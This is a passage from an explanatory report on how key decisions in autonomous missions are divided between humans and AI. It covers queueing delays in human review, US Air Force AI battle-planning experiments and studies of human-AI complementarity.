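# Human review, AI assistance and shared decisions in autonomous missions: speed, accuracy and cost

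## Missions, key decisions and the three designs

An autonomous mission is an operation in which a vehicle or software system does much of the work without continuous human control. Planetary rovers, drones, driverless cars and military planning systems all run such missions. Most of the choices are minor, such as a small steering correction, and software makes them without anyone watching. A few are serious, such as whether to treat an aircraft as hostile or whether to drive across ground that may give way. A human or an AI model can make these serious choices, or the two can divide them, and the engineers who build the system have to choose the arrangement before the mission begins.

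Research on this question goes by many names. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists ten related concepts, including human-autonomy teaming (people and autonomous agents with distinct roles who depend on one another) and human-AI teaming (a joint system that combines the strengths of both). None of these terms specifies who makes the final decision in a given case, so it helps to start with an example where that is clear.

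### One radar screen, three designs

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, built a simulated radar screen. Each moving dot on it is a contact, an object that the radar tracks, and some contacts are hostile. Clicking on a contact shows its speed, altitude, origin, weapons, electronic emissions and response to an identification request. The operator checks these readings against a decision tree, a fixed series of questions that ends in a label, and presses one of two buttons. A round lasts two minutes.

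In early trials, people needed 9 to 15 seconds on average for each contact. Each batch in the main experiment held 30 contacts. At 12 seconds per contact, one person would need six minutes to finish a batch, three times what the round allows, so somebody has to decide how to share out the work. No participant received more than 15 contacts in a round.

Centralised review sends every key decision to a human at a control centre, who decides without an AI recommendation. Here the operator works through the tree for one contact after another, and about twenty contacts still have no label when the two minutes end. When no decision arrives in time, the system takes a default action. Kaza and colleagues had the software label the leftover contacts at random, with roughly even odds, which they describe as a choice made for convenience. An air-defence unit would presumably want a better default than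 random labelling.

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI recommends and a human makes every key decision. The software would suggest a label for each of the 30 contacts, and the operator would still press every button. How much time this saves depends on what the operator does with the suggestions. An operator who still goes through the whole tree needs six minutes, while one who accepts each label on sight will finish comfortably but add very little to the software's judgement. The second operator is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing when it gives none, despite contrary evidence.

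A hybrid design lets the AI make some key decisions and refer the others to a human. Kaza and colleagues tested this design. Their software labelled most of each batch of 30 contacts and rarely referred more than nine to the operator, who decided those afresh without seeing the software's reading of them. It referred the contacts on which human review should reduce the expected cost of error the most. In *Losing the Loop*, written for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) instead propose mandatory human checkpoints wherever a military operation crosses a set threshold of escalation. Their rule depends on the stakes of a case, so a case can reach a human even when the software is confident about it.

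### Key decisions and decision architecture

A key decision is one where a mistake would have serious consequences and be hard to reverse, such as engaging a target or driving across uncertain ground. Labelling a dot on a screen matters only because it may lead to such a decision. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) similarly define high-stakes systems as those where errors have severe consequences, the situation is uncertain or urgent, and oversight has little chance of undoing a mistake. In their worked example, an AI at an imaginary airport recommends how to fit an unplanned landing into the queue, and the air traffic controller either accepts the recommendation or uses their own plan. They based the example on a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft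 sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency.

Larwood and colleagues apply their definition to whole systems, but one system usually involves decisions of very different importance. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gives two examples from the same control room. When software hands an aircraft over from one controller to another, the consequences are easy to predict and the risk is low. It is riskier for software to send an instruction to the aircraft, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The council advised less automation for uncertain and risky decisions. It therefore makes more sense to ask who should make a particular decision than how autonomous the vehicle should be.

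The decision architecture is the rule that sets who makes each decision in a mission, with what information and by when. Alemany, Morse and Easter (2007), in *Control Authority Network Analysis Applied to Lunar Outpost Deployment*, used nearly the same idea in a study for Constellation, NASA's programme at the time for returning astronauts to the Moon. They called it a control authority architecture and included the conditions under which authority passes from one party to another. One of their scenarios shows why those conditions are needed. Three decisions reach mission control at the same moment: a navigation check for a crew on its way to the Moon, a fault in spacewalk equipment at a lunar outpost, and a choice of path for a rover. If the rule only assigns decisions to mission control, the rover waits or gets a rushed answer from people occupied with something else. Alemany and colleagues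 ranked the three decisions by priority, left the navigation check with mission control and gave the other two to back-up deciders.

### Where the decision happens and who makes it

The word "centralised" conflates where a decision is made (at a control centre or aboard the vehicle) with who makes it (a human or an AI). In ordinary talk, moving a decision to the vehicle therefore sounds like handing it to a machine. Alemany and colleagues keep the two questions separate by listing a human and a machine option in each place for a flight to the Moon. The four possible deciders are the ground crew, the ground computer, the flight crew and the flight computer.

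Who makes a decision, whether an AI assists and where the decision is made are separate questions. Suppose an onboard AI proposes a course correction and an astronaut accepts it. This is a local, AI-assisted human decision, made without a message travelling to Earth and back. It is neither centralised nor autonomous in the sense of a machine acting alone.

The lunar study contains several such arrangements, and their names can be misleading. In the "Flight Crew" rule set, the onboard computer summarises and analyses the data, and the astronauts decide. In "Computer Only", the onboard computer proposes a decision and the astronauts confirm it, so the arrangement counts as AI-assisted because a human still makes the final decision. In "No Computer", the astronauts send their observations to Earth, the ground crew analyses them and decides, and the astronauts carry out the instruction. This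 counts as centralised review, even though there are trained people aboard the spacecraft.

In centralised review, a human decides at the control centre. AI-assisted decisions and hybrid designs specify who decides but not where, so engineers can put either of them at the control centre, on the vehicle or across the two. An experiment that compares a distant control centre with an onboard AI changes both the place and the decider, and either could cause a difference in speed or accuracy. To isolate the effect of the human, the experimenter has to keep the place the same.

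### Consent, exception and the loop

A human can control an AI's proposed actions in two ways. Under approval by consent, the system acts only if the human approves, while under approval by exception, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. The National Research Council's report places approval by consent at level 5 and approval by exception at level 6 on a ten-level scale of automation.

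If the operator doesn't respond, the vehicle holds off under consent and goes ahead under exception. The operator may agree, be looking at another screen, have too much to do or have lost the radio link, and the vehicle can't distinguish between these cases. Stopping is not always safe. A rover that waits for an answer on flat ground loses some time, but a driverless car that waits in a lane of moving traffic is a hazard.

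Airline pilots have used both arrangements for decades. *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. The survey recorded stated preferences, so it does not show which arrangement leads to fewer errors. Consent also does not guarantee that anyone has checked the proposed action. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems: when and why it breaks down*, 30 pilots flying test descents often failed to notice conflicts in the actions proposed to them.

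Approval by consent belongs to the AI-assisted design, because a human makes every key decision, even if some are made badly. Approval by exception is harder to classify, because a human decides only the proposals the supervisor reviews, including those the supervisor lets stand, and the AI decides the rest. An overloaded supervisor working by exception therefore runs something close to a hybrid design, except that nobody has chosen which cases the AI decides.

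Military writers more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Usually, the human in the loop has to approve each action, while the human on the loop watches and can step in, which roughly matches consent and exception. However, *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), an essay for NATO planners by two staff of a defence contractor, gives the human in the loop complete control to start or stop the automation, but gives the human on the loop control only over its planning. The human on the loop might then have no veto once the system is running. Cowen and Williams favour consent because it keeps the operator engaged, except in cases such as hypersonic weapons, where there is almost no time to answer. Because the loop phrases can mean different things, it is safer to state what the system does when nobody replies.

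### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of making and carrying out a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Engineers can automate each stage to a different degree. On the radar screen, gathering is almost fully automated, since the display already holds the speed and altitude of every contact, but the operator works through the tree by hand to analyse the contacts that reach them. Automation can also come at the last stage instead, as when a ground crew works out an engine burn on paper and the flight computer executes it to the second.

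Software can automate much of the early stages without making a recommendation. The National Research Council describes displays that highlight two aircraft on converging paths and grey out the rest, or that turn positions, headings and speeds into an estimated time to contact. The controller still chooses, but from fewer options than it seems, because a controller is unlikely to act on an aircraft that the display has hidden. Annett and Giordano similarly argue that operators of military systems at the middle levels of autonomy work inside "machine-curated options", but they do not measure the effect. Because displays can narrow the choice in this way, centralised review can be hard to distinguish from an AI-assisted decision. For example, software that sorts contacts by threat score instead of alphabetically nearly makes a recommendation.

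The ten-level scale describes the stage of choosing. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 4 it suggests a single action, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Centralised review sits at level 1. AI-assisted decisions run from about level 2, where the computer offers a full set of alternatives, to level 5. A hybrid design has no single level. In the radar experiment, the contacts that the software kept were at level 7 or above and those it referred were at level 1, so an average would not describe either group.

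Researchers dispute how much the levels predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the automation researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions often fail to match real-life observations. The National Research Council had already cautioned that its levels were qualitative and relative. The levels are a convenient way to state what a system does, but only trials can show how well people will perform with it.

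### What to measure

Decision latency is the time from the event that calls for a decision to the start of the action, so it includes much more than thinking time. Alemany and colleagues split a decision into seven steps (sensing, summarising, analysing, deciding, confirming, commanding and executing), and data may have to cross a communications link between any two of them. Latency also includes time spent waiting for the operator. If ten contacts appear together on the radar screen and the operator spends 12 seconds on each, the last has a latency of two minutes.

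The true positive rate is the share of real targets called targets, and the false positive rate is the share of non-targets called targets. Measuring errors requires both, because an operator who calls everything a target has a perfect true positive rate. In the radar experiment, a person who followed the decision tree perfectly would have a true positive rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 4.6%. The software used a simpler tree, which the experimenters deliberately made weaker, and its rates were 81% and 18%.

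Cost combines the different kinds of error into one total by giving each a penalty in points. Kaza and colleagues set the penalty at 12 points for a missed hostile contact and 8 for a false alarm. If 6 of the 30 contacts are hostile and the software labels all 30, it will on average miss about 1.1 hostile contacts and raise 4.3 false alarms, for a total of about 48 points. False alarms account for about 35 of those points, despite their smaller penalty, because there are many more harmless contacts than hostile ones. Different penalties could change how the designs rank. The model also allows a penalty for each referral to the human, which the experimenters set at zero.

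Link dependence is how much a design's performance falls when the communications link slows down, carries less data or fails. Alemany and colleagues describe a link by its maximum data rate, its delay due to distance, and its chances of transmission error and breakdown. A design may tolerate problems with one of these but not another. For example, a short text command can get through on a link whose data rate is too low for video.

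Task load is the number of tasks given in a fixed time, and workload is the mental effort they demand. Kaza and colleagues use task load as a stand-in for workload, which they consider reasonable for simple tasks with a fixed decision rule. Researchers can also ask operators about their workload using the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and similar factors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used it in a drone simulator, and the 11 people who completed the survey found correcting an AI much less demanding than controlling the drones fully themselves. When one person oversees several vehicles, a related measure is fan-out, the number of vehicles that person can handle without loss of performance.

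The table shows how each design divides the four stages between human and machine, and the last row shows where the decision is made.

| Stage | Centralised review | AI-assisted decision | Hybrid design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sensors, software or crew send data on every case to the control centre | Sensors and software supply both the AI and the human | Sensors supply the AI with every case; the human sees the cases that the AI refers |
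| Analysing it | Human, sometimes with software that summarises but does not recommend | AI analyses and recommends; the human may check | AI analyses every case; the human analyses the referred cases |
| Choosing an action | Human, for every key decision | Human, for every key decision | AI for the cases it keeps; human for the referred cases |
| Carrying it out | Starts on the human's command | Starts when the human approves | Starts on the AI's decision for the cases it keeps, and on the human's for the rest |
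| Place of the decision | Control centre | Control centre or vehicle | Control centre, vehicle or both |

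## Decision time: what human review adds and what AI removes

Decision latency is the sum of seven shorter times:

latency = sensing + sending + waiting + generating + judging + returning + acting

Sensing ends when a sensor and its software have registered the event. Sending is the time the data takes to reach whoever decides, and waiting is the time the case then spends in a queue. Generating means working out the possible actions, and judging means checking them and choosing one. Returning is the time the command takes to reach the vehicle, and acting is the time the vehicle needs to start carrying it out.

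The event sets a deadline, and the total decision time has to stay below it. Suppose a drone spots a truck that will drive out of view in 90 seconds, and an operator at a control centre has to choose whether to follow it. Sensing takes 3 seconds, sending 2, judging 12, returning 2 and acting 5. Generating options takes no time because there are only two. These stages total 24 seconds, leaving 66 seconds for the queue. If the truck stayed in view for an hour, a faster design would gain very little.

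The table shows how the other two designs change each part of the sum, compared with centralised review.

| Part of the latency | AI-assisted decision | Hybrid design |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | No change | No change |
| Sending and returning | No change if the human is at the control centre; close to zero if the human is aboard | Close to zero for the cases that an onboard AI keeps |
| Waiting | Shorter if the recommendation speeds up judging, longer if it slows judging down | Shorter, because fewer cases reach the human |
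| Generating | Much shorter where the options are complicated | Much shorter for the cases the AI keeps |
| Judging | Shorter or longer, depending on how the human uses the recommendation | Close to zero for the cases the AI keeps; no change for the rest if the human decides them afresh |
| Acting | No change | No change |

Which part matters most depends on the mission. For a rover on Mars, where a radio signal takes minutes each way, sending and returning can take longer than everything else. For a staff officer planning an air strike, generating is a large part. Waiting is the problem for the radar operator with 30 contacts and two minutes.

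### Why queues grow so quickly

A formula gives the average delay if cases arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and the time per case varies randomly around a fixed average. The arrival rate λ is the average number of cases that arrive per minute. The service rate μ is the average number the reviewer can finish per minute when never idle. W is the average time a case spends waiting and being reviewed.

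A new case finds on average N cases ahead of it, counting the one under review. Each takes 1/μ minutes on average, and so does the new case. (In this model, a half-finished review has on average as much time left as a fresh one, which keeps the algebra short.) Therefore:

W = (N + 1)/μ

The number of cases in the system also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay, a rule known as Little's law. If four cases arrive each minute and each stays for two minutes, there are eight in the system on average. So N = λW, and putting this into the first equation gives:

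W = 1/(μ − λ)

A reviewer who needs 12 seconds per case has a service rate of five cases per minute. The next table applies the formula to this reviewer. Its last column shows how often the total latency would exceed 90 seconds in the earlier example of the drone and the truck.

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Arrivals per minute | Average time in the system | Cases that miss the 90-second deadline |
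|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 24 seconds | 4% |
| 80% | 4 | 60 seconds | 27% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 4 minutes | 72% |

The reviewer works equally fast in all three rows. With no queue, they would miss the deadline about once in 650 cases, so anyone who tested them on single cases would conclude that human review was fast enough. From the second row to the third, arrivals rise by less than a fifth, but the average delay quadruples. Human review therefore often fails because too many cases arrive, even when each judgement is fast enough.

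The delay comes from irregular arrivals and uneven review times. If a case arrived exactly every 12.6 seconds and took exactly 12 seconds to review, the reviewer would be busy 95% of the time and no case would wait. With random arrivals, the reviewer is sometimes idle and sometimes gets several cases at once, and can't use the idle time to work ahead.

Real waits can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. If every review took exactly 12 seconds but arrivals stayed random, the average wait at 95% utilization would be about two minutes instead of four. Waits are longer when cases arrive in bursts, as when many driverless cars in a city request help at the same moment. When cases arrive faster than the reviewer can finish them, the formula no longer applies, and the queue grows until arrivals slow down.

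When a reviewer is busy 95% of the time, small changes have a large effect on the average decision time. A second reviewer who shares the queue cuts it from four minutes to about 16 seconds. A hybrid design in which the AI decides half the cases itself cuts it to about 23 seconds, provided the referred cases still take 12 seconds each. If the AI refers the hard cases and they take 20 seconds each, the average is 96 seconds. An AI recommendation that saves three seconds of judging per case cuts the average from four minutes to about 31 seconds, but one that adds two-thirds of a second, perhaps because the operator has one more line to read, would make the queue grow without limit.

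### Three planning experiments in 2025

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to measure how AI affects planning time. Most of the participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control post. In each two-week sprint, several companies and one Air Force team wrote software for a single part of this work, and the organisers compared results with and without the software.

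The runs without software resemble centralised review, and the runs with it were AI-assisted. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the sprints, stressed in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a human would always make the final decision. None of the three sprints appears to have tested a hybrid design. Most of the figures come from Air Force press releases and interviews with officers who ran the programme, and they do not include the number of trials or the spread of the results.

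The first sprint took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. US and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions, from striking to resupplying, were possible, permissible and desirable for a given unit or object. They first ran a scenario with their usual tools, then similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force press release, reports that the human-machine team's average decision time fell sevenfold. It also reports that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors comparable to the humans' own.

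The run without software came first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Giving half the crews the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software. It is also unclear whether people or software handled the extra problems. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that humans could address twice as many problems with the tools. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme at the time, says the software responded to the extra problems, but a software response is not yet a decision. The sevenfold figure is more useful because it refers to the team's decision time.

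In the second sprint, in July 2025, battle managers had to match each target with the best available weapon system. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

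A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of this sprint for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In the article, one battle manager explained that each tasking, an order to deal with a target, took him about ten minutes without AI, and that many arrived at once. This is the queue problem described above, with a much longer review time. The software gave him a ranked list of weapon systems for each tasking, often with reasons.

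Estimates of the speed gain in this sprint range from 16-fold to 400-fold. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same programme, said that human staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans, while the AI took about eight seconds to write ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from his figures that the AI was 400 times faster, measured in plans per second, but the wait for a complete set of plans fell by a factor of 120. A commander who needs one good plan benefits from the shorter wait but may gain nothing from the seven extra plans.

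Some of those fast plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that sent an infrared-guided weapon against a target in cloudy weather. The weapon may suit the target well on a clear day, so the operator has to think of the forecast to notice the mistake. Claude attributed such errors to the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

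The Department of War, by contrast, says the software's accuracy was on a par with human performance, and that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be true, because human plans fail too. Matching human accuracy is a modest standard if the humans are working fast on an unfamiliar problem, as the next sprint showed.

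### The 97% and 48% figures

In the third sprint, in September 2025, US, Canadian and British operators and seven software teams had to produce whole battle plans, such as a bomber's route together with the refuelling, surveillance and cyber support it would need. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software took less than a minute and the humans about 19 minutes. The best tool produced viable and tactically valid plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the humans.

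Here the best AI tool was more accurate as well as faster, but Ohlund expressed several reservations in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately set problems outside the operators' normal training and allowed one hour for them. People trained mainly for air operations had to protect a disabled navy ship or investigate a strange electromagnetic signal. One of them had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The 48% therefore measures how people performed under pressure on unfamiliar problems, and the same people would probably do better at planning an ordinary air strike.

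The operators were also unfamiliar with the data. They normally use classified networks with real performance figures, but the sprint used unclassified approximations so that companies could take part without months of security checks. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. The humans often forgot or misremembered these numbers, but the best tools did not. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore come from easier access to the tables. A simple look-up screen might have given the human planners part of the same benefit, but the experiment did not include one for comparison.

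The 97% also comes from the best of several tools, while the human figure seems to describe the operators as a group. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew. The company behind that tool had also put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance beforehand, and the one minute doesn't include this work. In a real operation the data would keep changing, and someone would have to prepare the new data for the tool, which would add to the latency.

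Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% score in that simulation therefore doesn't show that the developers had fixed mistakes like the cloud error in the second sprint, which was a failure to account for the weather. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The published figures also compare software alone with humans alone. They do not show how long an operator took to pick one of the software's plans, or how good the chosen plan was. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who worked on the sprints, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams will outperform any person or machine working alone. She may be right, but confirming it would require scoring the team's final choices.

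### The 2026 events

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in a single experiment, MASH. One tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and a third added the supporting forces and timing. Different companies built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Because MASH combined all three functions, it was a better test of total decision time than the earlier sprints, each of which had sped up only one part of the work.

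The only number so far comes from one participant. Captain Adam Sochia recalls in Henley's (2026) *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the tool, they finished five or six in that time, or about ten minutes each. His estimate covers finished taskings, so it is more relevant than a count of generated options, but his team had also had a week of practice. Henley gives no figures on how many plans were valid. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that the data analysis was still under way and he could report only initial trends.

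A further DASH sprint, which the U.S. Air Force dates to July 2026, again tested tools that recommend actions against targets and generate plans. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during play, and software that compared runs with and without the tools as they happened. The organisers must therefore have timings, but the article gives no timings or validity figures. No one has yet published figures that test whether the 2025 gains hold under these harder conditions.

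### Does a faster plan mean a faster decision?

Using AI to generate plans faster speeds up a mission's decisions only if generating plans takes up a good part of the total decision time, the time spent judging them does not grow by as much as generation time shrinks, and whoever acts on the plans can keep up with the new pace.

The share of total time spent generating options varies widely. An operator who labels radar contacts has only two labels to choose from, so a faster plan generator would not help. In the Air Force's own model of battle management, generating plans is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, according to Breaking Defense. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take 247 minutes, and cutting one step to a single minute would reduce the total to 229, a saving of about 7%. The steps are surely not equal, and generating plans may be among the longest,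 but the 19-fold gain applies to that step alone. MASH covered more of the process, which may be why Sochia's fivefold or sixfold gain is far smaller than the 120-fold gain for plan-writing in the second sprint, though the smaller gain is probably worth more in practice.

Judging may also take longer, because there are more plans to judge. In Claude's figures from the second sprint, the AI saved about 952 seconds of writing and produced ten plans, while the human staff produced three. If an operator checks all ten and spends more than about 95 seconds on each, the review takes up all the time saved. This rough calculation slightly understates the AI's advantage, since the human staff would presumably have reviewed their own plans too. But 95 seconds is not long to consider fuel, timing, weather and the rules of engagement, especially when the errors are subtle.

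No operator could review 300 options per problem. Even at 12 seconds each, 6,000 options would take 20 hours to read, and the software produced them in one hour. The tools therefore rank the options so that the operator looks only at the top few. This shortens the review, but it means the software rejects nearly every option before a human sees it. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that with a human "on the loop", the computer makes all the recommendations and sets their priority and order, and the human makes some final decisions. The decision is still AI-assisted if the human chooses every plan that goes ahead, but the quality of the choice now depends heavily on the ranking.

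The number of options is therefore a poor measure of progress. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying too much on such numbers and compares this to the American "body count" in Vietnam. A better measure would be the time until a human chooses a plan that independent experts later judge valid.

Checking is quickest when the operator already has a rough idea of the right answer. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's purchasing of command systems, makes this point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, and wants to start with narrow uses of AI where operators have a good intuition for what the results should look like. Operators in the third DASH sprint instead faced problems they found strange. The AI's advantage in writing plans was largest on these problems, but humans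 probably also need the longest to check its work on them. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions", a good foundation that still needed work. The time an operator spends finding and finishing the missing part should also count toward the latency.

The plan also needs approval from someone with the authority to order it. Ohlund points out, in Henley's report on MASH, that an air battle manager can't order a space or cyber operation and instead prepares the options for a general, so the plan joins a second queue. Suppose the general needs ten minutes on average for each decision. If the battle managers send up one plan an hour, the queue formula gives an average of 12 minutes from arrival to decision. If an AI tool lets them send up 5.5 an hour, the average rises to two hours. The tool may still help overall, since the taskings behind those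 plans would otherwise have piled up with the battle managers. But the general has become the bottleneck, and making the planning software even faster would only lengthen the queue.

The DASH results are still important. Where people spend ten or twenty minutes writing plans by hand, an AI that does it in seconds will probably speed up the final decision, though by much less than 120-fold. The first sprint's sevenfold gain and Sochia's estimate both support this, and both come closer to measuring decisions than the counts of options do. The crew can also use the time saved to check the plans. With a 20-minute deadline, a crew that spends 19 minutes writing plans has one minute to judge them and act. If the AI writes them in one minute, the crew has 19 minutes, enough to spend a minute and a half on each of ten plans and still act in time.

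## Errors: when a human and an AI together do better than either alone

Researchers call it augmentation when a human and an AI together do better than the human alone, and complementarity, or synergy, when they do better than either alone. Suppose a human labels 80% of radar contacts correctly, an AI labels 90% correctly, and the human with the AI's advice labels 86% correctly. This is augmentation but not complementarity, because the pair does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone.

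If the law requires a human to make the decision, the AI only has to improve on what the human would have decided without it. On accuracy alone, an engineer who is free to choose any design can justify using both only if they do better together than either would alone. The published figures from the third DASH sprint don't show whether either condition was met, because they score software and humans separately.

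### Different errors, and knowing whom to trust

Take 100 contacts and the same two accuracies. If the human and the AI make their mistakes independently of each other, the expected numbers are:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 72 | 8 |
| Human wrong | 18 | 2 |

With only two possible labels, the human and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They disagree on 26 contacts, and a pair that settled every disagreement correctly would score 98. The pair can do better than the AI alone only if the human is right on some of the ten contacts the AI gets wrong. If the human also mislabelled all ten, no way of combining their answers could raise the score above 90.

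It also needs a way to tell who is right in each disagreement. Compared with following the AI every time, each correct override adds a point and each mistaken one subtracts a point. If the human overrides the AI eight times and is right six times, the pair scores 94. If the human is right only twice, the pair scores 86, as in the opening example. Someone who chose the eight overrides at random would be right about 31% of the time and score about 87.

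*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this rule, assuming that the pair keeps any answer on which the human and the AI agree. For the pair to do better than either alone, the human must be right more than half the time when the final decision sides with the human against the AI, and the AI must be right more than half the time when the decision sides with the AI. If the AI is more accurate overall, the condition on the human is sufficient by itself.

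Two equally accurate AIs can differ in how much they help an operator, because one may be better at signalling when it is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence tracked whether they were right. Participants were more likely to beat both their own unaided score and the AI's when the AI's confidence was more informative.

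### The 2024 meta-analysis

The most cited evidence on complementarity is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. MIT Sloan (2024) announced it as the first large-scale meta-analysis of the question. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

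The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. A positive number means the pair did better.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| The same, creation tasks only | +0.19 |
| The same, where the human was stronger alone | +0.46 |
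| The same, where the AI was stronger alone | −0.54 |

In a decision task, participants choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 results and may be due to chance, but the difference between it and the loss on decision tasks is statistically significant. Labelling a contact and approving a battle plan are decision tasks, while drafting the plan is closer to a creation task.

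Whether the human or the AI is better alone makes a larger difference, as two tasks from one of the experiments show. The participants came from the same pool and used the same interface, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

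In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis mostly covers the AI-assisted design. Only three experiments gave humans and AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is closer to a hybrid. Their average effect was +0.22, but this is based on only four results, and the true effect could easily be zero.

The experiments also varied widely, so the average is a poor predictor of how any single system will perform. The baseline is slightly too strict, because taking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate how good the better party is. This matters most when the human and the AI perform about equally well, and it is unlikely to explain a loss as large as −0.54.

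### What happens when the two disagree

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians made their own diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the clinicians were right when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right when they overruled the AI |
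|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in the last three studies, the only ones where the clinicians were right in more than half of their overrides. The clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI in these three studies and less accurate in the other four. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same split. The largest gain comes from one of the smallest studies, in which seven orthopaedists looked at 12 X-rays. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so they show how clinicians respond to advice of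 a given quality but not how good medical AI is.

Counts reported by Campagner and colleagues suggest that the clinicians in the four failures rejected the AI's advice too often. They kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements. They rejected correct advice 1,339 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice only 169 times, so the pairs would have scored higher if the clinicians had trusted the AI more. Campagner and colleagues instead call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but these clinicians overrode the AI often, only in the wrong cases. Over-reliance on advice is a real problem elsewhere.

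### Studies with newer models

The 2024 meta-analysis covers mostly image classifiers and similar tools that predate current language models. Its results also changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023. One might therefore have expected better AI to remove the loss.

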